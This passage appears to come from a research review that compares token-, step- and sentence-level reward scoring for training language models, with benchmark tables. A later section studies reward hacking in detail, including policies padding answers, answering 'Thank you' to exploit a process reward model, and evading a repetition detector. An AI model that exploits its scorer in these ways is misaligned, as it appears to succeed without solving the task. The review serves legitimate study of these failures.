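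These figures limit how many tokens can matter much, but they don't identify which ones do. Ko and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a single token can matter a great deal, by restarting generation on either side of a sharp drop in value.

Credit is uneven even at the level of steps. In He and Li's data, 27% of the steps in wrong answers had a measured advantage of exactly zero, 43% had a negative advantage and 30% a positive one. In correct answers, 33% of steps had a negative advantage. Sampling noise can reverse the sign of a small effect, so the true shares may be lower, but giving every step in an answer the same credit is probably inaccurate.

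When a few tokens hold most of the credit, precise scores are more useful, but noise also does more damage. Suppose 10 tokens in a 200-token answer each change the value by 0.15, the other 190 have no effect, and a scorer's error at every token has a standard deviation of 0.05. The important tokens' scores stand out clearly from the noise. But the squared effects add up to 0.225 and the squared errors to 0.5, so an update that uses all the scores contains more noise than signal. Setting every score between −0.10 and +0.10 to zero would remove all but about nine of the tokens that have no effect and keep most of the important ones. A token scorer with moderate errors could therefore be useful if training uses only its largest scores.

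## Do token rewards train better policies than step rewards?

A scorer that locates errors imprecisely may still be useful in training, so the more practical test is the accuracy of the policy it helps train. Ideally, researchers would train two policies with the same scorer, labels, algorithm and amount of computation, and change only whether they score tokens or steps. Few experiments come close. Many compare a complete token-level method with an outcome reward, and others also change the training data or the scoring formula.

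### PRIME against an outcome reward

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that has the same leave-one-out baseline but uses only the outcome reward. Both runs started from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before reinforcement learning and after 240 training steps.

| Benchmark | Before | Outcome reward only | PRIME |
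|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode (code) | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average, as printed | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| Average of the seven rows | 28.8 | 38.1 | 41.0 |

The paper reports an average of 36.9 for the outcome reward, which would put PRIME 4.1 points ahead. But the seven outcome-reward scores average 38.1, so the lead is 2.9 points. The size of the lead also depends on when training stops. PRIME averaged 36.8 after 80 steps, 36.5 after 160 and 41.0 after 240.

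Other runs make it more likely that the lead is real. PRIME finished 3.7% ahead in an 800-step run, and about 4.4% ahead when the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt instead of four. Adding PRIME's token rewards also improved training with REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method), GRPO and PPO.

Cui and colleagues also claim that PRIME is 2.5 times as sample-efficient as RLOO, because it reached RLOO's accuracy on the training problems in 40% of the steps. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds, 28% longer than RLOO's 531 (the paper reports 24%), so PRIME needed about half the total time. Updating the scorer took almost as long as updating the policy, but generating the answers took longer than either. PRIME's extra work therefore lengthened each step by a smaller proportion than it would have in Singh and colleagues' experiments, where the answers were short.

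These runs don't compare tokens with steps. PRIME's gain may also come from the learned score it adds for the whole answer, since the policy learned less well when the token scores served only as a baseline. An ordinary value network also distinguishes between tokens but brought no improvement over plain REINFORCE, so distinguishing between them was not enough to produce PRIME's gain.

To compare token and step rewards with all else equal, a trainer could add up the log-ratios over each step and give every token in the step the same credit. This might make little difference to PRIME, because each token's advantage already includes the rewards of all later tokens. In the earlier example, scoring by steps would only extend the faulty token's advantage of −0.70 to the tokens after it in the same step.

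### Five token scorers in one setup

Chen and colleagues compared five token-level scorers, including Q-RM, with an outcome reward model. They built all six from Llama-3-70B-Instruct using the same pairs of correct and wrong answers, then used each model to train a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct policy. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, which was 45.33% before reinforcement learning.

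| Scorer | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| Attention weights (ABC) | 46.72 | 45.81 |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy | 47.00 | 46.70 |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Yang and colleagues' averaged token scores | 48.53 | 47.08 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 |

Under REINFORCE, Q-RM beat the outcome reward model by 4.7 points, but the other four token scorers did worse than the outcome model. Scoring smaller units therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, even with the same training data and scorer size.

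Under PPO, three of those four did better than the outcome model. The discount factor may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.9 for their PPO-based methods, instead of the usual 1. At 0.9, a reward that arrives 50 tokens later counts for about 0.5% of its size. An outcome reward therefore has almost no influence on the early part of an answer, while token rewards still affect nearby tokens. Q-RM avoids this problem because its advantages don't sum later rewards, so the REINFORCE column is probably the fairer comparison.

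Policies trained on the outcome model's scores also did better with algorithms that compare several answers to a prompt. With four answers per prompt, they reached 49.32% under GRPO and 50.25% under RLOO, higher than policies trained with any token scorer except Q-RM. The Q-RM policy scored about 3 points higher than the best policy trained on outcome scores.

Q-RM's result is stronger evidence for token scores than PRIME's, because Q-RM's trainer uses each token's score directly and adds no outcome reward, so badly placed scores would do more harm. Chen and colleagues also found, with a Llama-2-7B policy, that training mainly made low-scoring tokens rarer without making high-scoring ones much more common. This would make sense if most of the benefit came from avoiding a few damaging tokens.

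Policies trained with Q-RM also kept more variety in their answers. Before reinforcement learning, the policy solved 55.5% of MATH problems at least once in 16 attempts. The share rose to 64.2% after PPO with Q-RM, but fell to 51.1% after GRPO and 47.4% after RLOO.

One weakness of the comparison is that Chen and colleagues tuned Q-RM's two main settings but used recommended settings for the other methods, although they tuned the learning rates for all the reinforcement learning runs. The scorers were also more than 20 times as large as the policy. In smaller experiments where the scorer and policy each had 8 billion parameters, Q-RM still beat the outcome model and the DPO log-ratio, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on a much larger scorer.

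Outside mathematics, the advantage was small. On AlpacaEval 2, REINFORCE with Q-RM won 27.1% of comparisons after correction for length, and REINFORCE with the outcome model won 26.5%. Under PPO, Yang and colleagues' older token scorer did slightly better than Q-RM. On a reading-comprehension task, Q-RM averaged 0.592 and the outcome model 0.581, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.07.

### Q-RM against a step-level PRM

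To compare Q-RM directly with step scoring, Chen and colleagues trained a step-level PRM on PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of human labels for solution steps. The policy trained with PPO peaked at 28.20% on MATH using the PRM and 31.60% using Q-RM. The Q-RM policy passed the PRM policy's best result after about one eleventh as many training samples.

The two reward models differed in more than whether they scored tokens or steps. The PRM learned from human judgements of steps, while Q-RM learned from final-answer labels on responses from nine open models. Several of those were Llama models, so Q-RM's training responses may have been closer than the PRM's to what the Llama policy wrote.

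The PRM was also a weak baseline. Training with it raised the policy's accuracy on MATH by only 0.6 points, from 27.57% to 28.20%. Almost any policy that was still improving would soon pass 28.20%, so the elevenfold reduction in samples is less impressive than it sounds. If the discount factor of 0.9 also applied to the PRM, a reward at the end of a 20-token step would have counted for only about an eighth of its full value at the step's first token, a handicap that Q-RM, which rewards every token, would not have had.

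Even so, the PRM did better than most of the other token scorers. Under PPO, ABC and the two log-ratio scorers scored 27.4% to 27.9% on MATH, and only Yang and colleagues' method, at 30.9%, beat the PRM. This experiment suggests that Q-RM is a good scorer, but it doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from scoring tokens.

### Dividing a step score among its tokens

P2T allows a cleaner test because its token rewards come from an existing step-level PRM. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems in three ways and tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 48.0% with outcome rewards alone, 50.6% when every token also received the score of its step, and 53.8% when P2T adjusted that score using the tokens' influence.

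The last two runs used the same PRM, training problems and algorithm, so better labels or a better scorer can't explain the 3.2-point gain. Of all these experiments, this comparison comes closest to varying only whether rewards are given per token or per step.

Wu and colleagues also changed one part of P2T at a time.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default | 53.8 |
| Four strengths of adjustment, from 0.25 to 1.0 | 53.2 to 53.8 |
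| Using the sign of each token's influence | 52.6 |
| Null token: average of the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| Null token: vector of zeros | 51.4 |
| Null token: end-of-turn marker | 50.3 |
| PRM: Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 52.4 |
| PRM: Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.0 |

The choice of null token affects how P2T divides the adjustment among a step's tokens, but not the step's total reward. The 3.5-point spread between null tokens therefore supports the idea that it matters which tokens receive the extra reward, as MRTPO's shuffling test also did.

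However, the gain is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment. P2T's adjustment improved accuracy more than introducing the step score did, but at the default strength of 0.5 it adds only half of one step score, shared among all the tokens of the step. In a 200-token step, where every token already receives the full step score, this raises the total reward by 0.25%. The adjustment affects the update most if a single token receives all of it. Even then, if the tokens' gradients have equal length and are at right angles, the part it adds is only 3.5% (0.5/√200) of the length of the update from the step score alone. For a 20-token step, the figure is 11%.

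The strength of the adjustment also made little difference. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, even a weak adjustment raised accuracy by about 3 points, and making it four times as strong brought no further gain. This may be because the run with undivided scores was unlucky, but the paper gives only one figure per setting, so readers can't check. It is also unclear, as noted earlier, which of P2T's two published formulas produced the results. The experiment is good evidence for dividing step scores among tokens, but it should be repeated several times before anyone relies on the 3.2-point figure.

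The quality of the PRM mattered at least as much as whether rewards went to tokens or steps. Replacing the default PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, with the weakest alternative lowered P2T's result by 3.8 points to 50.0%, slightly below the 50.6% from undivided scores with the default PRM. Someone training a policy might therefore gain more from a better step scorer than from token-level credit.

Wu and colleagues also compared P2T with other token rewards, using the model and training data from the PRIME paper. Averages over six mathematics and coding benchmarks were as follows.

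| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.3 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 33.5 |
| PRIME | 36.0 |
| SPRO | 38.4 |
| GRPO with P2T | 40.7 |

PRIME again beat an outcome reward on average, but it did worse than GRPO on both coding benchmarks. P2T had an advantage over PRIME because P2T's scorer had already been trained to rate reasoning steps, while PRIME's learned from outcome labels during training.

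SPRO's 2.4-point lead over PRIME is harder to explain. SPRO bases its token rewards on the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference model. In Singh and colleagues' test, the raw ratio was no better than shuffled credit at showing where to change an answer. SPRO may process the ratio in a way that makes it more useful, or methods may gain accuracy for reasons unrelated to how well they locate credit.

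### Sentences instead of tokens

Chat answers have no agreed reasoning steps, so researchers have tried sentences as a middle unit. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, argue that a single token often carries too little meaning to score accurately. Their method first uses a separate model to split the response into sentences. The reward for sentence cᵢ is the change in the reward model's output over that sentence,

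r(cᵢ) = r(text up to the end of cᵢ) − r(text up to the end of cᵢ₋₁),

and the score for the whole response is a weighted sum, Σ wᵢ r(cᵢ). The weights depend on how closely the model's internal state after each sentence matches its state at the end of the response. The reward model learns the weights from ordinary preferences between whole responses. If every weight were equal, the intermediate outputs would cancel and leave an ordinary response-level reward model.

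Qiu and colleagues trained their scorers from Llama-3.1-8B and used them to train Llama-3.2-3B policies. The token-level baseline was Yang and colleagues' method. DeepSeek-V3 judged the policies' answers to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the policy trained on sentence rewards.

| Opponent | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 79.1 | 62.0 |
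| Policy trained with a response-level reward model | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Policy trained with a token-level reward model | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Policy trained on the total of the sentence rewards | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| Policy trained on a response-level model's scores for each sentence | 76.5 | 59.5 |

Before the length correction, the lead over token rewards is barely distinguishable from chance, since 805 comparisons have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. After the correction, the lead is large, which suggests that the token-trained policy won some comparisons by writing longer answers. The lead over the response-level model, however, almost disappears after the correction.

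The comparison with the total of the sentence rewards tests the effect of giving rewards more often, because the same sentence-level model produced both signals. One policy received each reward at the end of its sentence, and the other received the total at the end of the response. The policy with separate rewards won 55.8% of comparisons. This supports giving rewards within a response, but the comparison doesn't test whether sentence rewards work better than token rewards.

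The last row shows what can happen when a reward model scores units it wasn't trained to score. Qiu and colleagues used the differences in an ordinary response-level model's output as sentence rewards. The resulting policy lost 76.5% of comparisons to the one trained with the sentence-level model. Nikulkov also found that a reward model trained only on complete answers gives unreliable scores for partial answers.

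Another experiment suggests that the scoring formula mattered more than the unit. Qiu and colleagues removed both the differences and the learned weights, and averaged the model's outputs at the ends of sentences. This is the closest sentence-level equivalent of the token-level baseline, which averages its scores over tokens. The resulting policy won only 40.1% of comparisons with the full method, while the token-trained policy won 46.6%. So tokens seem to have done better than sentences when both methods used plain averages, although this comparison is indirect and the 46.6% is not corrected for length.

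Sentence scoring also depends on finding the right boundaries. With the smallest of three segmentation models, the policy had a win rate of only 39.0% against the version with the default model. Poor boundaries therefore hurt the policy more than switching to token rewards did. The largest segmentation model did no better than the default and made training about 20% slower.

### Segments, turns and sampled values

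A segment can also be shorter than a sentence. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) give one reward to each short run of tokens that is complete in meaning, with boundaries that adapt to the text. They suggest that treating each token as an action may be "oversubtle". Shentao Yang, one of the lead authors, also led the 2023 paper on averaged token scores that Chen and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues used as a baseline. Yin, Yang and colleagues describe their results on three chat benchmarks as competitive, which doesn't mean that segments always beat tokens.

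Developers of log-ratio rewards have also moved to units larger than a token for tasks with several turns. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* scores whole actions. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores whole turns of a conversation, because inferring token credit from sparse outcomes produces a noisy signal. Both settings have natural boundaries between units, which a mathematical solution lacks.

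VinePPO estimates values by sampling continuations, but sources describe the unit it scores differently. Zhang calls it token-level value estimation, while Cui and colleagues group it with methods that sample extra continuations for each step. They say this requires about ten times as many rollouts as sampling complete answers alone. That figure fits sampling at step boundaries much better than sampling after every token, which would take at least 200 continuations for a 200-token answer. VinePPO's results are therefore better treated as evidence about step-level credit, even though its values could in principle be defined at any token.

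### The comparisons side by side

Results from different papers can't be combined into one ranking. Cui and colleagues report that their starting model solved 66.2% of MATH-500, while Wu and colleagues report 48.1% on MATH for the same model under different test conditions. That gap is several times as large as most differences between training methods. Zhang also avoids ranking results across papers. The table therefore gives only differences measured within a single paper, in percentage points unless marked as win rates.

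| Comparison | Winner | Margin | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME against an outcome reward, mathematics and code | PRIME | 2.9 (4.1 as printed) | PRIME adds a learned score for the whole answer |
| Q-RM against an outcome reward model, mathematics, REINFORCE | Q-RM | 4.7 | Scoring formula and amount of tuning |
| Four other token scorers against the same outcome model | Outcome model | 1.0 to 2.8 | Scoring formulas |
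| Q-RM against a step-level PRM, MATH, PPO | Q-RM | 3.4 | Labels, training answers and probably the effect of discounting |
| P2T against undivided scores from the same PRM, mathematics | P2T | 3.2 | Very little, but only one figure for each setting |
| P2T against PRIME, mathematics and code | P2T | 4.7 | P2T's scorer had already learned to judge steps |
| Sentence rewards against token rewards, chat | Sentences | 53.4% win rate (62.8% corrected for length) | Differences between outputs and learned weights |
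| Sentence rewards against their total, chat | Separate rewards | 55.8% win rate (53.4% corrected for length) | Same scorer |

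## What goes wrong when a policy is optimised against token rewards

A policy that trains against a learned scorer for long enough may learn to raise its score without solving more problems. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. Token scoring could make it worse, because a scorer that produces hundreds of numbers per answer can be wrong in more places than one that produces ten. Of the experiments below, only PRIME's used learned token scores. The others scored steps, segments or an agent's actions, so their results apply to token scoring only if the failure doesn't depend on the size of the unit being scored.

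### A scorer that falls behind the policy

A scorer fixed before policy training becomes less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from the scorer's training data. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a typical case, in which a scorer trained on 10,000 rollouts rated an agent's actions. The agent's score on validation tasks kept rising during training, while its success rate peaked and then fell. The paper names this drift and training the scorer on too few rollouts as possible causes.

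To test how drift affects token rewards, Cui and colleagues ran PRIME twice with a log-ratio scorer already trained on 500,000 answers. They froze the scorer in one run and updated it on the policy's latest answers in the other. To measure its accuracy, they paired correct answers with wrong ones and counted how often the correct answer had the higher total score. The frozen scorer started out accurate but gradually got worse, while the updated one improved. The policy trained with the updated scorer also did better.

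This is good evidence for updating the scorer, but it concerns an answer's total score, not how credit is divided among its tokens. Part of the frozen scorer's decline may also be due to the policy improving, since a better policy's wrong answers can be harder to tell from its correct ones. Both runs included the verified outcome reward, which may be why the policy with the frozen scorer fell behind instead of collapsing.

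### Small errors that add up

Suppose a scorer rates every token 0.005 too high, and the trainer adds up the token rewards and the outcome reward.

| Answer | Outcome reward | Accumulated bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The extra 200 tokens add as much reward as a correct answer, and one more token would give the wrong answer the higher total. Seven extra tokens cancel the log-ratio penalty of −0.035 in the earlier example. Random errors are less dangerous. If each token's score has an independent error of 0.05, ten times the bias, the typical error in the total is 0.7 for the short answer and 1.0 for the long one. These errors average out over many answers, but the bias doesn't, so the policy can learn to exploit it.

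A step scorer with a bias of +0.1 per 20-token step would produce the same totals, so small units alone don't cause the problem. Token scores are easier to exploit if their bias doesn't shrink along with the unit, or if a token that is easy to add has an unusually high score. If every line break scored +0.115, nine extra line breaks would add more reward than a correct answer. To exploit a step scorer, the policy would need a whole step that scores highly.

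Step scorers have failed this way in practice. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained policies against two existing types of step scorer without verified outcomes. Rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell, because the policies had learned to write long, repetitive answers.

One scorer estimates h, the probability that a step is the first fatal mistake, and rewards the step with log(1 − h). This reward is never positive, so adding steps can't increase the total reward. Without verified outcomes, a policy trained with this reward reached 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for one trained with an ordinary step-level process reward model. The same formula could apply to tokens, but the scorer was also trained on labels marking the first wrong step. Without those labels, its accuracy at choosing the best of 128 answers fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. Most token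 scorers are trained only on outcomes, so using the formula with them might not give the same protection.

### PURE: the worst step instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame most of the reward hacking that step-level PRMs cause on summing the step rewards. They trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train policies on mathematics problems. The table shows one answer from their training runs, in which the policy spends three steps thinking about the problem and six solving it. The PRM gave four of the solution steps negative rewards. Summed credit is the total reward from a step onwards, before any baseline is subtracted.

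| Step | PRM reward | Summed credit | Min-form credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

Summing rewards encourages thinking steps and discourages other steps, so the policy learned to produce thinking steps without solving the problems. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

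Their alternative, PURE, credits each step with the lowest reward still to come, so that an answer is only as good as its worst step. In practice the trainer first reweights the rewards,

r*ᵢ = rᵢ exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and then sums r* as usual. With a small T, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest reward. The last column of the table uses T = 0.1, the value in the experiments. Adding steps can't raise the minimum, so padding no longer pays.

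PURE delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. When the PRM was the only source of reward, verified accuracy dropped sharply at about step 270 while the PRM's rewards rose. The policy had learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so the lack of a solution afterwards couldn't lower the high scores it gave these harmless openings. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses PURE's method and reports that some policies trained with a supervised PRM hacked it too quickly to be worth evaluating.

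Cheng and colleagues then gave the policy verified outcomes for a tenth of the problems, which kept training stable. But training collapsed in another run with this mixture, which used Qwen2.5-7B and doubled the PRM's rewards. At gradient step 361, the checking program first accepted long, highly repetitive answers as correct. By step 365, both rewards and accuracy had fallen sharply. The PRM didn't penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. Giving a reward of 0 to answers flagged by a repetition detector helped little, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed. Cui and colleagues call exact matching against a known answer "unhackable", which seems too strong given this run.

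The lesson about summing applies only partly to token rewards. This PRM gives most correct steps a reward close to 1, so the total grows as steps are added. A log-ratio scorer gives zero to tokens whose probabilities its training did not change, so its total need not grow with length. PRIME sums token rewards, yet its policy was still improving late in a run of 592 training steps. That run also updated the scorer and used verified outcomes for every problem.

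Taking the minimum is also less suitable for tokens. If every token's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of 200 errors is typically about −0.14. The minimum would then often pick out the token with the most negative error instead of the most harmful token. The "Thank you" exploit might be easier to prevent, because a token scorer also scores the end token and could penalise stopping there if it had learned to.

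### Rewarding tokens that are merely less bad

PRIME's normalisation can create an incentive that isn't in the scorer's rewards. Before summing the token rewards, the trainer subtracts b, the average token reward in the other answers to the same prompt, from each one. If the scorer overrates all tokens equally, this removes the bias. But on a hard prompt where most of the other answers are wrong, b tends to be negative. Suppose b is −0.010 and a filler token has a reward of −0.004. Its normalised reward is +0.006, so 200 such tokens add 1.2, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. On an easy prompt with b at +0.010, the same token would get −0.014, and the policy would gain by writing less.

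Subtracting a constant b from every token's reward changes an answer's total reward by b times its length, which the policy controls. An ordinary baseline doesn't have this effect, because it stays the same whatever the policy writes next.

Cheng and colleagues saw the step-level version of this problem. When they subtracted the average step reward at every step, answers with more steps lost more reward, and the policy learned to write its whole answer as one step. They fixed this by summing the rewards first and then subtracting the same number for every token of the answer. The same change would work for token rewards.

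### Too much weight on an accurate reward

A dense reward can also do harm when the scorer isn't faulty. In a separate study, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 32 updates, adding their Monte Carlo reward for six segments to the GRPO advantage with different weights. With a weight of 5, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Over eight seeds, accuracy at this weight averaged 12.4 points below GRPO's.

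The reward's direction didn't deteriorate. After removing the part that reweighting whole answers could produce from both the reward's contribution and the reference gradient, the cosine between them stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 at checkpoints every four updates. Padding doesn't explain the loss either, because answers stayed within 1% of their length in runs that gave the reward a low weight. But the policy's entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimisation.

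Normalisation may have contributed here too, because the trainer centred the segment rewards within each answer. Suppose the six segments of a wrong answer change the chance of success by −0.30, −0.10, −0.10, −0.05, −0.05 and 0. Their mean is −0.10, so after centring, the last segment gets +0.10 even though it didn't change the chance of success. Centring also makes the dense rewards add up to about zero in both correct and wrong answers. Only the GRPO term then favours correct answers as a whole, and dense rewards with a weight of 5 can outweigh it.

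Segment rewards measured with fresh continuations can't go out of date and have no learned blind spots, so neither problem explains the danger of giving them too much weight. The same danger should therefore apply to token scores, probably more strongly because token scores are noisier. The figure of 5 doesn't carry over to token scores, because it depends on how the trainer scaled the segment rewards.

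### What the remedies protect and what they give up

Updating the scorer during training protects mainly against errors in an answer's total score. If bias gives a wrong 400-token answer a total of +2.0, PRIME's loss converts that to an 88% probability that the answer is correct, and the next update lowers the total. The scorer can still credit the wrong tokens, because the labels cover only whole answers. Training this way also means giving up scorers that need step labels, such as the PRM behind P2T, and the direct information those labels provide about where mistakes occur. Updating does not protect against a faulty checking program. If the program accepts repetitive answers, the scorer will learn to reward repetition.

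Verified outcomes protect against responses that score well without reaching the right answer, such as "Thank you". They leave the differences between token scores intact but add the same credit to every token, which brings back the noise of outcome rewards. They also require problems whose answers a program can check. Verifying a small share of the problems isn't always enough. When Cheng and colleagues trained with summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25 even with verified outcomes for a tenth of the problems. With PURE, the same share raised average accuracy from 48.3% (printed as 49.3%) to 53.3%, but nine-tenths of the gain came from a single 40-problem test, so the stability of training is better evidence for this remedy.

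Giving token rewards a low weight limits the damage from these failures and from any that nobody has foreseen, but it also limits the benefit. Singh and colleagues' policies did about as well with token-reward weights from 0.25 to 1 as with plain GRPO.

P2T's step-score baseline limits the damage when token scores favour the wrong tokens within a step, but it also removes most of the difference between tokens. It doesn't help when the step score itself is wrong, so the thinking steps and "Thank you" answers that Cheng and colleagues' PRM wrongly scored highly would still have received high rewards.

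Averaging token rewards over an answer removes the direct gain from length. The bias in the first example becomes 0.005 for both answers, so the correct one scores clearly higher. But averaging also makes the penalty for a mistake smaller in longer answers. A single fault of −0.55 lowers the average of a 200-token answer by 0.0028 and that of a 400-token answer by 0.0014, so the policy can reduce the penalty by padding. If the trainer uses the average as the reward, every token gets the same value, and the reward no longer shows where the fault occurred.

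Q-RM and Gao and colleagues' prefix-value learning use averaging only while the scorer is learning, so they keep a separate score for each token. The trainer doesn't sum Q-RM's scores afterwards, but if it sums the log-ratios from prefix-value learning, a bias can build up again.
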